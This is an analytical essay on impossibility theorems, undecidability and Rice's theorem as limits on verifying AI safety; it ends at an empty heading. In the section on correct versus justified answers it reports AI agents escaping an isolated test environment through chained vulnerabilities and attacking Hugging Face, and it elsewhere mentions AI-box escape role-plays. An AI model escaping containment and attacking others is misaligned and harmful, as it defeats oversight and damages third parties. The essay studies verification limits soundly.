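# Impossibility Results and Non-Existence Proofs as Evidence About AI Systems

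## What it means to say that an AI property cannot exist

An impossibility theorem is a proof that, under stated assumptions, nothing in a stated class meets a stated condition. Early examples come from mathematics. No fraction equals the square root of two, and no construction with straightedge and compass turns a circle into a square of the same area. In the 1930s Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing proved impossibility theorems about formal proof and mechanical calculation, and AI researchers now build on their methods. Some argue that no future system can have certain safety guarantees. Others use non-existence proofs to give guarantees, for example by proving that no input makes a program crash. Both groups want conclusions about inputs and systems that nobody has tested.

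Non-existence claims about AI can be about a single system, a class of systems, or a method. A claim about a system is that it never shows a certain behaviour on any input, as in "This language model never outputs a certain customer's password, whatever the prompt". A claim about a class is that no system in it has a certain property or combination of properties, as in "No program that people trust is both always truthful and as capable as people". A claim about a method is that no procedure correctly tells which systems in a class have a property, as in "No checker sorts all programs correctly into safe and unsafe". In conversation, people can express any of these as "safe AI is impossible", but they are logically separate. For example, even if no checker sorts all programs correctly, people can still prove that individual programs are safe.

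### Formal models and specifications

A theorem is a statement that follows logically from assumptions, which are the statements its proof takes as given. If a real system does not satisfy one of those assumptions, the theorem supports no conclusion about that system. Because proofs require precise statements, proving something about an AI system requires a formal model, which is a mathematical description of the system, and a specification, which states precisely what the system must or must not do.

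*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) formally models a language model as a function that assigns to every prompt a probability distribution over finite strings. Each call draws one string from the distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *BEAVER* (2025), which presents a verifier for language models, describes the same process one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Given the text so far, the model returns a probability for every next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities at each step. A specification in *BEAVER* is a yes-or-no check on the output. The check can be a string match, a tool that analyses code, a trained classifier, or a second language model acting as judge, provided that it runs deterministically.

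Read strictly, the claim that a model "never outputs the password" is false of every standard language model, however it was trained. The last step in such a model is a function called softmax, which gives every token a probability above zero, so every finite string of tokens has some positive probability after every prompt. (Rounding in real hardware can turn a tiny probability into zero, a detail that a formal model may keep or drop.) A provable claim therefore needs either a weaker specification, such as "the probability of the password stays below one in a billion", or a different formal model, for instance one in which the system always picks the most probable token. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) takes the second approach. It checks a bounded version of text generation, built on a small number of the most probable tokens at each step, and one of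 its checks looks for predefined strings such as protected phrases. A string that cannot occur in the bounded process may still occur, rarely, in the unbounded one.

Claims about a class depend just as much on definitions. The example about truthful and capable programs comes from *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025). In the paper, an AI system takes an instance of a task and either answers it or abstains. The system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, however often it abstains. It is trusted if some set of people assume that it is accurate. It is human-level if it has a nonzero probability of solving each instance for which a human has a provably correct solution. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once.

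The simplest version of the argument concerns a deterministic AI system that always finishes and whose task is to judge whether a program eventually stops. One possible program runs the AI system on the program's own text, loops forever if the verdict is "this program stops", and otherwise stops at once. An accurate system cannot return that verdict, because the program would then loop forever. So the program does stop. Anyone who trusts the system can use this reasoning to prove that the program stops, even though the system itself can never give that answer.

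The proof needs the trust assumption, even though trust is a fact about people. Without it, people know only that the program stops if the system is accurate, and they have no proof that it is. The definition of "human-level" is also strict, since a single missed instance disqualifies a system. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting instances. Theirs is a worst-case result, meaning that it concerns the hardest case in a class, and it doesn't show how common such cases are.

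### Turing machines and two senses of induction

A claim that no method can exist covers every possible procedure, including those nobody has thought of, so it needs a formal model of procedures in general. The usual choice is the Turing machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a machine with a finite number of internal states and an endless tape of squares, each holding one symbol. At each step the machine reads one square, and its current state and that symbol determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. The encyclopedia gives an example that starts on a blank tape and writes 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever. In its first state the machine writes a 0, moves one square right and switches to the second state. There it writes a 1, moves right and switches back. Its table also contains rules for reading a 1, which it never uses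 because it never reads one.

That last remark is a claim about a system over an endless run. One might come to believe it in two ways, and unfortunately both are called induction.

Empirical induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, with a risk of error. One could watch the machine for a million steps, see that it never reads a 1, and conclude that it never will. David Hume objected to treating such an inference as proof because the next case can turn out differently without contradiction, as Henderson explains in *The Problem of Induction*. A well-known example from arithmetic is the formula $k^2 - k + 41$, which gives a prime number for every whole number $k$ from 1 to 40, but gives $41^2$, which is not prime, for $k = 41$.

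Mathematical induction, by contrast, is a form of proof: one proves a statement for the first step and then shows that each step passes it on to the next. Take the statement "the square under the machine's head, and every square to the right of it, is blank". It holds at the start, when the whole tape is blank. Suppose that it holds at some step. The machine writes on the current square and moves right, onto a square that was blank and has only blank squares beyond it, so the statement holds at the next step as well. Hence it holds at every step, and the machine never reads a 1. Nobody had to watch the machine run. (Computer scientists call a condition of this sort, one that every step preserves, an invariant.)

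Turing asked a closely related question about all machines: is there a procedure that can determine, for any given machine, whether it will ever print a certain symbol? He proved that no Turing machine can do this. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine can compute whatever any procedure can compute. If the thesis is true, no procedure can do it either. The proof about the small machine above still holds, because it concerns only that machine.

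### Undecidable, confirmable, sound, complete

Turing's printing question is undecidable, which means that no procedure halts with the correct answer in every case. Only questions with infinitely many cases can be undecidable. For a single program, the answer is either yes or no, so either "print yes" or "print no" is a correct procedure, even if nobody knows which. It is therefore a mistake to call the safety of one particular model undecidable in this sense.

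A weaker notion, confirmability, is often more useful. A property is confirmable if some procedure eventually detects it in everything that has it and never reports it in anything that lacks it, though the procedure may run forever when the property is absent. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, compares such a procedure to a smoke alarm, because only its ringing is conclusive. In his example, an AI assistant writes small programs, and a gatekeeper must decide from the code whether each one may run. The rule is that a program must never perform a forbidden operation. Breaking the rule is confirmable because one can run the program and wait for a forbidden operation. The number of steps before it occurs is finite evidence that anyone can check. Pérez-Acle uses a reduction from the halting problem (the question of whether a given program ever stops) to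 prove that keeping the rule is not confirmable.

A sound checker never approves a system that breaks the rule, and a complete checker approves every system that keeps it. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. The claim about a method is that, for the class of all programs, no checker that backs each approval with finite, checkable evidence is both sound and complete. Pérez-Acle says explicitly that this does not mean deployed agents fail, and that no probability of harm follows from it.

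Whether an impossibility result holds depends on the formal model. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports a result by Agarwal on checking whether a system has a given alignment property on all of its inputs. For feed-forward networks, in which data passes through a fixed series of layers once, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. For systems that can compute anything a Turing machine can, it is undecidable. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes a similar distinction, with a safety property being decidable for a fixed finite structure, though in the worst case the computation is too large to carry out.

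Undecidability theorems about AI usually assume that both the checker and the programs it checks have unlimited memory and time, although real computers have finite memory. Assuming this of the checker makes an impossibility theorem stronger, since a task that is beyond an idealised checker is beyond any real one too. But allowing the checked programs unlimited resources makes the theorem weaker, because it enlarges the class that the checker must handle, and the hard cases may all be programs that no physical computer can run.

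### Five reasons why something may be impossible

The kinds of claim above differ in what they say does not exist. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, sort the theorems differently, by the reason for the impossibility. Their survey covers results from mathematics, physics, economics and AI safety, and has five categories:

- Deduction results limit what anyone can prove or compute with certainty, as Turing's theorem does.
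- Indistinguishability results concern different causes that produce the same data, so that no amount of data can tell them apart.
- Induction results start from the fact that a finite body of experience always fits more than one general rule.
- Trade-off results show that several desirable properties cannot all be at their best together, as in Kenneth Arrow's theorem on voting systems.
- Intractability results concern problems that are solvable in principle but need more time or memory than anyone has.

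In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy also found that some of the theorems are too specific, or rest on implicit assumptions that limit their use. They mark several well-known entries in their table as unproven, including Goodhart's law, the observation that a numerical measure of success tends to become a less reliable guide to success once people aim at it. They list their own three new results as proof sketches.

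The most telling case Brcic and Yampolskiy discuss is Yampolskiy's own theorem that humanity cannot remain safely in control of a superior intelligence. The proof uses self-referential commands and rules out only "explicit" control, in which the agent takes each command literally. They point out that the same proof applies to control over human beings, and even to a person's control over himself. People do control themselves to a useful degree, so the theorem's notion of control must be much stricter than the one that matters in practice.

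Their general conclusion is that nobody can ever prove with complete certainty that an AI system is safe, though probabilistic guarantees remain attainable. Their first reason, the limits of deduction, seems too quick. Those limits rule out a checker that works for all programs, but a full proof about one system can be easy, as the little machine that never reads a 1 shows. Their second reason, that AI systems sit in a physical world whose axioms nobody knows, is harder to answer. A proof concerns a formal model, and people can only find out by empirical induction whether the hardware, the users and the surroundings match that model.

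Each kind of claim extends to cases that nobody has tried. A claim about a system extends to prompts that nobody has typed, a claim about a class to systems that nobody has built, perhaps on designs that do not exist yet, and a claim about a method to checkers that nobody has devised. What does a proof of each kind establish about those cases, and how much of it still holds when the real system differs from the formal model?

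## How claims of existence and non-existence bear on each other

"No prompt makes this model output the password" means the same as "every prompt fails to make this model output the password". In general, "no x has P" is equivalent to "every x lacks P", and the negation of both is "some x has P". Logicians write the equivalence as $\neg\exists x\,P(x) \equiv \forall x\,\neg P(x)$, where $\exists$ stands for "there is at least one" and $\forall$ for "for every". A non-existence claim is therefore a universal claim, and a proof of it must cover every member of the class. A single member that has P, called a witness, refutes the non-existence claim and proves the existence claim.

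A non-existence claim is also trivially true if the class it is about is empty. *Popper on Scientific Statements* (1978) gives the pair "There are no non-black ravens" and "There are no black ravens". Both are true if there are no ravens, so they conflict only when combined with the claim that at least one raven exists. Similarly, "no superintelligent system is safe" and "no superintelligent system is unsafe" are both true of existing systems as long as none is superintelligent. People who argue about superintelligence usually mean all possible systems, so they have to specify which systems they count as possible.

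### Failed searches and complete ones

If a class is infinite, no finite number of failed searches proves that it contains no witness. The formula $k^2 - k + 41$ first fails to give a prime at $k = 41$, but a first failure can come much later, as a conjecture from number theory shows. Let $M(x)$ be the number of whole numbers from 1 to $x$ that are products of an even number of different primes, minus the number that are products of an odd number of different primes. The number 1 counts as a product of no primes, and numbers in which a prime repeats are left out. For example, $M(10)$ is −1. In 1897 Franz Mertens conjectured that the size of $M(x)$ never exceeds $\sqrt{x}$. According to *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021), he relied on numerical evidence. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the conjecture in 1985.

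Nobody can yet name a number at which the Mertens conjecture fails. Kim and Nguyen (2025), in *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture*, show only that the smallest such number is below $\exp(1.96 \times 10^{19})$, which has about 8.5 quintillion digits. *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums* (2025) describes attempts to find its exact value as futile for now.

A complete search of a finite class proves whether the class contains a given object. A sudoku is valid only if its clues allow exactly one solution, and for years people wondered whether 16 clues could be enough. The mathematician Gordon Royle, looking for a 16-clue puzzle, compiled a list of close to 50,000 puzzles with 17 clues, which supported a good statistical argument that no 16-clue puzzle existed. Adding each of the 65 missing digits in turn to a 16-clue puzzle would give 65 different 17-clue puzzles with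 the same solution, and no known solution had more than 29 such puzzles. Still, a 16-clue puzzle might have existed in a grid that nobody had examined.

McGuire, Tugemann and Civario (2012), in *There is no 16-Clue Sudoku*, searched every completed Sudoku grid for a 16-clue puzzle and found none. They treated grids that differ only trivially, such as by a renaming of the digits, as the same, which left about 5.5 billion cases. The search took a year and used about 800 processor-years of computation. It counts as a proof because they knew their list of grids was complete, though it also depends on their program being correct.

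No search is needed to show that a seven-clue Sudoku can't have exactly one solution. Seven clues use at most seven of the nine digits, so swapping two unused digits throughout any solution gives a second one. This argument covers every seven-clue puzzle at once. A proof about an infinite class has to work similarly, since nobody can check the members one at a time.

Real computers are finite, so in principle a complete search could prove them safe. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, point out that a machine with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ states. Real machines have billions of bits, so nobody can check every state. Nobody can check every prompt either, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ prompts of exactly 20 tokens. Testing every case is therefore as infeasible for these finite classes as it is for infinite ones.

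### What observation can settle

Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, treats natural laws as non-existence claims. He restates the law of conservation of energy, for example, as "There is no perpetual motion machine". One working perpetual motion machine would refute the law, but observation cannot verify it, because nobody can search the whole world, past and future. By contrast, one white raven verifies the existence claim "there are white ravens", and no observation can refute that claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Karl Popper* makes the same point about unicorns, since failing to see one in a particular place does not establish that there are none elsewhere.

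Popper stresses that the logic is symmetrical, since the negation of each kind of claim is a claim of the other kind. The asymmetry arises because an observation reports a single case, while the claims have no limits in space or time. Anyone can settle whether there is a raven in this room by looking. An existence claim can also become testable when a theory narrows the search. Popper's example is element 72, hafnium, which chemists searched for without success until Niels Bohr predicted several of its properties.

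Many claims about AI combine existence and non-existence. One example is the claim that some possible AI system is safe, meaning that it never misbehaves on any input. Observation alone can neither verify nor refute this claim, because the safety of any given system is itself a universal claim, and however many systems people break, the next one may be unbreakable. Kang and Kim separate claims of this type from simple existence claims, which need only a finite check of the witness, such as a test run of a proposed exploit.

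### The order of "every" and "some"

Every person has a mother, but it does not follow that one woman is the mother of every person. The step from "for every A there is some B" to "there is a single B for all A" is a fallacy, although the reverse step is valid.

For a mathematical example, consider the function $M(x)$. For every $x$ there is a constant $C$ such that $|M(x)| \le C\sqrt{x}$, which is trivial because $C$ can depend on $x$. In 1885 Thomas Stieltjes made the much stronger claim that a single constant works for all $x$. As *Some instructive mathematical errors* recounts, he never published his proof, and most experts believe that the claim is false. A 1985 result ruled out only the constant 1, so it leaves his claim open.

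The same distinction matters for checkers. "No checker is right about every system" means that for every checker there is a system that it misjudges. But there can be no system that every checker misjudges. Suppose one checker always answers "safe" and another always answers "unsafe". Every system is either safe or not, so one of these two checkers is right about it. Similarly, for any finite list of systems, there is a checker that is right about all of them. Ten systems have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible lists of verdicts, and a checker that stores the correct list makes no mistakes on those ten.

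If no checker is right about every program, then each checker is wrong about infinitely many. Kang and Kim prove a version of this by contradiction. If a checker made only finitely many mistakes, adding a table of corrections would produce a checker that makes none. The programs that one checker misjudges may be easy for another.

### Correct answers and justified ones

A checker that always answers "safe" is right about every safe program, but its answer gives nobody a reason to run one, because it gives the same answer for dangerous programs. A correct answer is justified only if something connects it to the facts of the case. Kang and Kim use a demanding standard, under which a statement is assured only when someone has a formal proof of it in a consistent formal system chosen beforehand. They call a machine a "lucky guesser" if its answers are right but it has no such proof that they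 will be.

The formal system has to be fixed before the statement is chosen, because otherwise anyone could add the statement as an axiom and prove it in one line. The order of "every" and "some" matters here too. Every true statement of arithmetic can be proved in some consistent theory, but Gödel showed that no single consistent theory whose axioms a machine can list proves them all.

Kang and Kim apply their standard to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents combined several previously unknown vulnerabilities to get out. Each passed test had established a fact about one case, and no test had covered the agents' route. By Kang and Kim's standard, a system that has passed a million tests has the same status as one that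 has passed a single test if neither has a proof. That is correct about proof, but it ignores that a million passed tests can be stronger evidence than one. Royle's list gave people a good reason to doubt that a 16-clue sudoku existed before anyone had proved that none did.

When there is no proof that a program is safe, people often confuse four statements. Suppose that everyone is looking for proofs within one fixed theory:

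1. Nobody has found a proof that the program is safe.
2. The theory contains no proof that the program is safe.
3. The program is not safe.
4. No program of this kind can be safe.

Each statement follows from the one below it, provided the theory is consistent and includes basic arithmetic. If no program of this kind can be safe, then this one is not. If this one is not safe, some run of it breaks the rule. The theory can prove that this run breaks the rule, since the proof only has to follow the program step by step. Because the theory is consistent, it cannot also prove that no run breaks the rule. And if the theory contains no proof of safety, nobody has found one in it.

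None of these steps works in reverse. As Kang and Kim observe, a series of failed attempts looks the same whether no proof exists or nobody has found one yet. A program can also be safe when the theory cannot prove it. One example is a program that lists all the proofs in the theory, one after another, and performs a forbidden operation if it ever finds a proof that 0 = 1. If the theory is consistent, the program is safe. But Gödel proved that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so this theory cannot prove that the program is safe, although a stronger theory can. An unsafe program may also need only a small repair. The escape of July 2026 refuted a claim about one test environment but left open whether anyone can build a secure one.

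### Existence proofs with and without an example

An existence proof is constructive if it supplies an example or a method for producing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* gives a non-constructive proof that there are irrational numbers $a$ and $b$ for which $a^b$ is rational. If $\sqrt{2}^{\sqrt{2}}$ is rational, then $a = b = \sqrt{2}$ is such a pair. If it is irrational, then $a = \sqrt{2}^{\sqrt{2}}$ and $b = \sqrt{2}$ is such a pair, because $a^b = \sqrt{2}^{2} = 2$. The proof shows that a suitable pair exists but does not determine which one it is. Fresno State's *lecture notes 12* include a constructive proof of the same claim, with $a = \sqrt{2}$ and $b = \log_2 9$, for which $a^b = 3$.

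The notes give another example using twin primes, which are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. There is a whole number that equals 1 if and only if there are infinitely many twin primes. The number 1 meets this condition if there are infinitely many, and 2 does if there are not, but choosing between them requires solving the twin prime problem. Similarly, choosing the right one of the two constant checkers for a given program is as hard as judging the program.

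The mathematician Hermann Weyl complained that non-constructive proofs "inform the world that a treasure exists without disclosing its location". In many such proofs, one assumes that no x has P, derives a contradiction, and concludes that some x has P. Constructive mathematicians accept that the assumption is false, but they don't accept that such an x exists until they have an example or a way to construct one. They do accept proofs by contradiction of non-existence claims. For example, the usual proof that no fraction equals the square root of two begins by assuming that there is such a fraction, and it is fully constructive.

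Suppose each case can be checked for a property P, and someone has proved that the cases cannot all lack P. Most mathematicians would agree that checking the cases in order must eventually turn up an example, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this may not happen before the end of the universe. The disproof of the Mertens conjecture leaves mathematicians in much the same position. Odlyzko and te Riele assumed that the conjecture was true, which let them express $M(x)/\sqrt{x}$ as a sum of many waves. They then found a point where enough of the waves line up to force the ratio beyond the conjectured limit somewhere, contradicting the assumption. Kim and Nguyen's upper bound makes the search for a counterexample finite, but still far too long for anyone to complete.

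A non-constructive proof that some prompt extracts the password would refute the claim that none does. But the proof would not identify the prompt, so it would not enable developers to block that particular prompt or attackers to use it. Likewise, a non-constructive proof that some AI system is both useful and safe would refute the claim that none can be, without showing anyone how to build it.

### Larger and smaller classes

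A non-existence claim about a class also applies to every subclass. No 9×9 sudoku has only 16 clues, so no symmetrical 9×9 sudoku does either. The claim may not hold for a larger class. On an 8×8 grid 14 clues can be enough, and adding two more correct digits to such a puzzle gives a valid sudoku with 16 clues, so "There is no 16-clue sudoku" is false if the class includes other grid sizes. Existence claims do hold for larger classes, because an example in one class also belongs to every class that contains it.

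A proof that nothing meets a set of conditions together does not rule out something that meets only some of them. The main theorem of *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* is that no universal procedure can certify the safety of a highly expressive AGI "infallibly, completely, and tractably". By itself, this leaves room for procedures that give up one of the three, for example by taking an impractically long time. Similarly, Panigrahy and Sharan extend their impossibility result to judging whether a program ever enters a "harmful" state, but only for AI systems that meet their definition of "well-behaved" and never enter such states themselves. The result does not cover AI systems that do enter harmful states, but few people would want to use those as safety checkers.

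Claims about methods involve two classes, the checkers and the systems they judge. Suppose no checker in one class is right about every system in another. Removing checkers keeps this claim true. So does adding systems, because a checker that was right about all of the larger class would also be right about the original one. But removing systems may make the claim false. No procedure decides for every Turing machine whether it halts, but *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) notes that the question is decidable for machines with two symbols and two states.

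No verifier can be complete for arbitrary properties, because some properties of programs are undecidable, some properties depend on facts about the open world, and others are subjective and have no correct answer. But complete verifiers do exist for restricted domains, such as checking whether a given proof follows the rules of its formal system. *Grading the Graders* (2026), which ranks ways of verifying the reasoning of language models, concludes from this that engineers should always ask which domain to choose rather than whether complete verification is possible. That seems too optimistic, because a restricted domain helps only if it contains the systems and properties that people care about.

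### "Almost none" and "none"

A proof that almost no member of a class has P does not prove that none does. "Almost none" has several precise meanings in mathematics. One is density zero, where the share of members with P shrinks towards zero as one examines more of the class. Square numbers, for example, make up one in a thousand of the first million whole numbers and one in a million of the first trillion, though there are infinitely many of them. For continuous quantities, the corresponding term is measure zero. A line segment has a midpoint, even though a point chosen at random on the segment has probability zero of landing exactly there.

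Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013) prove in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* that a single fast procedure gives the correct answer for a share of all $n$-state programs that approaches 100 per cent as $n$ grows. Their Turing machines have a tape with a left end, and a computation is over, but doesn't count as having halted, if the head runs off that end. In its early steps, a randomly chosen program moves its head left and right like a random walk, so it nearly always runs off the tape before it repeats a state. Checking for this takes at most $n$ steps of the program. The halting problem for the whole class is still undecidable. Hamkins and Miasnikov add that their argument doesn't work for tapes that are endless in both directions, another common formal model.

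How rare something is also depends on how one counts. Hamkins and Miasnikov note that almost all C++ programs do nothing if one counts every faulty program as doing nothing. They also show that, for any set of numbers, there is a set of density zero that contains the same information. So anyone who claims that harmful prompts are rare has to specify how prompts are drawn, such as by sampling them from ordinary use. An attacker instead searches for a prompt that works.

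## Proofs that no checker can judge every program

Computer scientists often prove that no procedure can do a task by showing that a procedure that did it could also be used to solve the halting problem. The proof that no checker can sort all programs into harmful and harmless works this way, so it depends on a proof that the halting problem has no solution.

Suppose that a program H always finishes and is always right about whether a program p halts on an input x. Programs are text, so a program can take any program as its input, including itself. We can therefore write a program G that takes the text of a program p and runs H to find out whether p halts when given its own text. G loops forever if H answers that p halts, and halts if H answers that p runs forever. When G runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what H answers about it. H is therefore wrong about G, so H cannot exist.

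We can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops, but there is no general procedure for confirming that a program runs forever. If there were, we could run it alongside the program and wait for one of them to finish. That would determine whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They imagine a function Harm(R, x) that always finishes and returns "true" if running program R on input x would harm people, and "false" otherwise. A control program would call this function before every run and block the run if the result is "true". They leave harm undefined and assume only that the programming language includes an operation, HarmHumans, that harms people and takes a finite time.

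They then write a two-line program called HaltHarm. Its input is a Turing machine T together with an input I for that machine. The first line runs T on I, and the second performs HarmHumans. Running T on I harms nobody, because a Turing machine only changes symbols on a tape. The proof takes three steps:

1. If T halts on I, HaltHarm goes on to its second line and harms people. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets there.
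2. So Harm, applied to HaltHarm and the pair (T, I), returns "true" if T halts on I and "false" if it does not.
3. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so no program computes Harm.

The argument hardly depends on intelligence or harm. Replacing HarmHumans with "print the letter X" gives a proof that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever print an X, which is close to Turing's original result.

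To extend this result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent program must be able to simulate every Turing machine, but that assumption is not enough. An interpreter for a full programming language can still simulate every Turing machine after its HarmHumans instruction is deleted, yet it never performs HarmHumans on any input, and one can prove this by reading its list of instructions. If the interpreter keeps that instruction and runs whatever program its input contains, no procedure can decide for every input whether the interpreter will do harm, because the inputs take the place of the programs in the proof. Which interpreter a powerful AI system would resemble depends on its design.

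Alfonseca and colleagues also claim that a harm checker has to simulate the program it judges, but a proof can cover an endless run without simulating it, as the invariant did for the machine that writes 0, 1, 0, 1. They conclude that, in practice, people will at best have to accept an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. But a checker can avoid errors entirely if it may abstain, and if it must always answer, no small error rate can hold for every program. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that flips coins, and is right with probability at least 2/3 on each program, could be turned into one that is always right by working through longer and longer sequences of coin flips until one verdict had more than half of the total probability. Since no checker is always right, a low error rate can only be an average over some population of programs, and anyone who quotes one has to say which population.

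### Rice's theorem and what it leaves out

In 1953 H. G. Rice proved a much more general result about the functions that programs compute. A program's function pairs each input with an output, or with nothing if the program never halts on that input. Rice's theorem states that if some computable functions have a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has that property.

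The proof again puts a computation in front of a program. Suppose that the function that gives no output for any input lacks P. (If it has P, the same argument works for the property of lacking P.) Let q be a program whose function has P. For any machine M and input w, we can write a program that first runs M on w, ignores the result, and then runs q on its own input. If M halts on w, this program computes the same function as q, so its function has P. Otherwise it never outputs anything, so its function lacks P. A procedure that decided P would therefore decide whether M halts on w.

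Alfonseca and colleagues state Rice's theorem too broadly, as if it covered every non-trivial property of a Turing machine, and infer that nobody can decide whether a machine is superintelligent. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, gives a counterexample to this broad version. Some machines have exactly ten states and others do not, and anyone can tell which by counting the states. Fox calls a trait semantic if any two machines that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it, and syntactic otherwise. Rice's theorem covers only semantic traits.

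Fox suspects that many of the traits people care about are syntactic. If ChatGPT took a year over each reply, it could still compute the same function, but Fox would not call it intelligent. Speed is syntactic because pointless loops can slow any program down without changing its function. Fox makes a similar argument about morality, using a driverless bus that has less than a second to choose between going over a cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car. Containment may also depend on more than the output. A machine could write a secret into its memory, erase it and then print something innocent, but anyone watching the memory would see the secret.

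Fox is right about Rice's theorem, and also points out that a trait the theorem doesn't cover can still be undecidable. One example is "has an even number of states and halts on every input". This trait is syntactic, since adding an unused state can change whether a machine has it. But a procedure that decided it could also be used to decide whether any machine halts on every input, which Rice's theorem rules out. We would first add an unused state to any machine with an odd number of states, then run the procedure.

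The HaltHarm proof doesn't use Rice's theorem, so Fox's objection doesn't affect it. Fox accepts that harm is undecidable if only a machine's output counts, but regards the question as open for containment in the wider sense that includes leaks from memory. The same construction seems to work for this wider sense too. A program can run T on I in a coded form that reveals no secret, and then print a secret. The program is contained if and only if T never halts on I. Fox still expects containment to be undecidable, partly because of role-playing experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, played a confined AI and talked his way out three times in five. Those experiments are evidence about whether people can keep a persuasive system confined, but they don't show whether a procedure can tell which programs are contained.

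The objection does work against the claim about superintelligence. Nobody has defined intelligence precisely enough to prove it decidable or undecidable.

### What a finite record can confirm

A question can be undecidable while one of its two answers is confirmable. Pérez-Acle examines three rules that a gatekeeper might apply to programs written by an AI assistant:

- **Safety:** the program never performs a forbidden operation B.
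- **Confidentiality:** the program receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and publishes the same sequence of values whichever it is. Differences in timing don't count.
- **Response:** the program eventually answers every input.

As described earlier, a procedure can confirm every safety violation, but none can confirm the safety of every safe program. A program that runs M on w and then performs B is safe exactly if M never halts on w, so a procedure that could confirm safety in every such case could also confirm that M runs forever on w whenever it does, which is impossible in general.

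An observer can confirm some leaks by comparing the two published sequences, for instance when a program publishes the secret bit itself, but other leaks can't be confirmed this way. A program might publish a 0 at once if the secret bit is 0, and otherwise publish a 0 only after running M on w. If M never halts, one sequence contains a 0 and the other stays empty, which is a leak. Nobody can confirm this by watching, because the missing 0 may only be late. Compliance isn't confirmable either. A program that runs M on w and then publishes the secret bit keeps the rule only if M never halts.

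For the rule about response, too, no checker can confirm every case of compliance, and none can confirm every violation. For compliance, take a program that, given the number n, runs M on w for n steps, loops forever if M halts within that time, and otherwise answers 0. It answers every input if and only if M never halts on w. For violations, take a program that ignores its input, runs M on w, and answers once M halts. It breaks the rule if and only if M never halts on w. A checker for either would therefore be able to confirm that M never halts whenever that is true, which no checker can do for every M and w.

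Pérez-Acle traces all of these results to one condition. He defines a record as a list of what a program visibly does at the start of its runs on finitely many inputs. A class of programs that depends only on visible behaviour is confirmable exactly when some procedure can list a set of records such that a program belongs to the class if and only if its behaviour matches a listed record. "Has performed B" meets this condition because nothing the program does later can undo it. "Never performs B" fails because the program may perform B after the record ends, and "answers every input" fails because a record covers only finitely many inputs.

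It follows that if a rule about visible behaviour permits some programs and forbids others, at most one of the two groups is confirmable. A program that runs forever without doing anything visible must belong to one group, and membership of that group is not confirmable, because a program that has done nothing so far may still do something. The rules also differ in difficulty. An imaginary device that answered every halting question correctly could decide safety, but not confidentiality or response.

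Pérez-Acle advises rule writers to require something a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. Compliance with such a rule can be confirmed, but the rule is weaker because a program can publish the statement and then do harm.

### Safe programs that resist proof

These theorems limit what any one method can do, but they do not identify a program whose safety nobody can establish. For single programs, the obstacle is mathematical. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs B if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is a few lines long and easy to read, but it is safe if and only if no such number exists. That is Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or disproved.

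Mathematicians have found no counterexample below $4 \times 10^{18}$, so the program passes every test of practical length. Pérez-Acle ran it for up to a million steps, which covered the even numbers up to 2,000,004, and saw no violation. As a control, he ran a similar program based on the false conjecture that every square is below one million. The test detected a violation at step 1,001.

If Goldbach's conjecture is false, running the program long enough will show that it is unsafe. Ordinary arithmetic could verify any counterexample with a finite calculation, and so refute the conjecture. So if someone proved that ordinary arithmetic can neither prove nor refute the conjecture, there could be no counterexample, and the program would be safe.

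Someone may yet prove that Goldbach's program is safe. But if a gatekeeper approves only programs that a fixed theory proves safe, and that theory is consistent and includes enough arithmetic, the gatekeeper can never approve the program described earlier that performs B if it finds a proof of 0 = 1 in the theory. A stronger theory can prove that program safe, but a gatekeeper that relies on the stronger theory can't approve the version that looks for a proof of 0 = 1 there.

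Pérez-Acle constructs a similar program for any sound checker that backs its approvals with certificates. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs B if it finds one. Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program work with its own text in this way. If the checker approved this program, the program would perform B, and the checker would not be sound. So the checker never approves it, the search never ends, and the program is safe. The program needs little code beyond the checker's own. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple sound checkers, whose code ran from 64 to 409 characters, and each program added about 940 characters to its checker's code. None of the checkers approved the program written against it, and none of the programs performed B within 100,000 steps.

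The programs in these examples have no practical use, so a gatekeeper could refuse them all without loss. Refusal is a loss only if a useful program's safety depends on a question this hard, and the theorems do not show how often that happens.

### What a time limit changes

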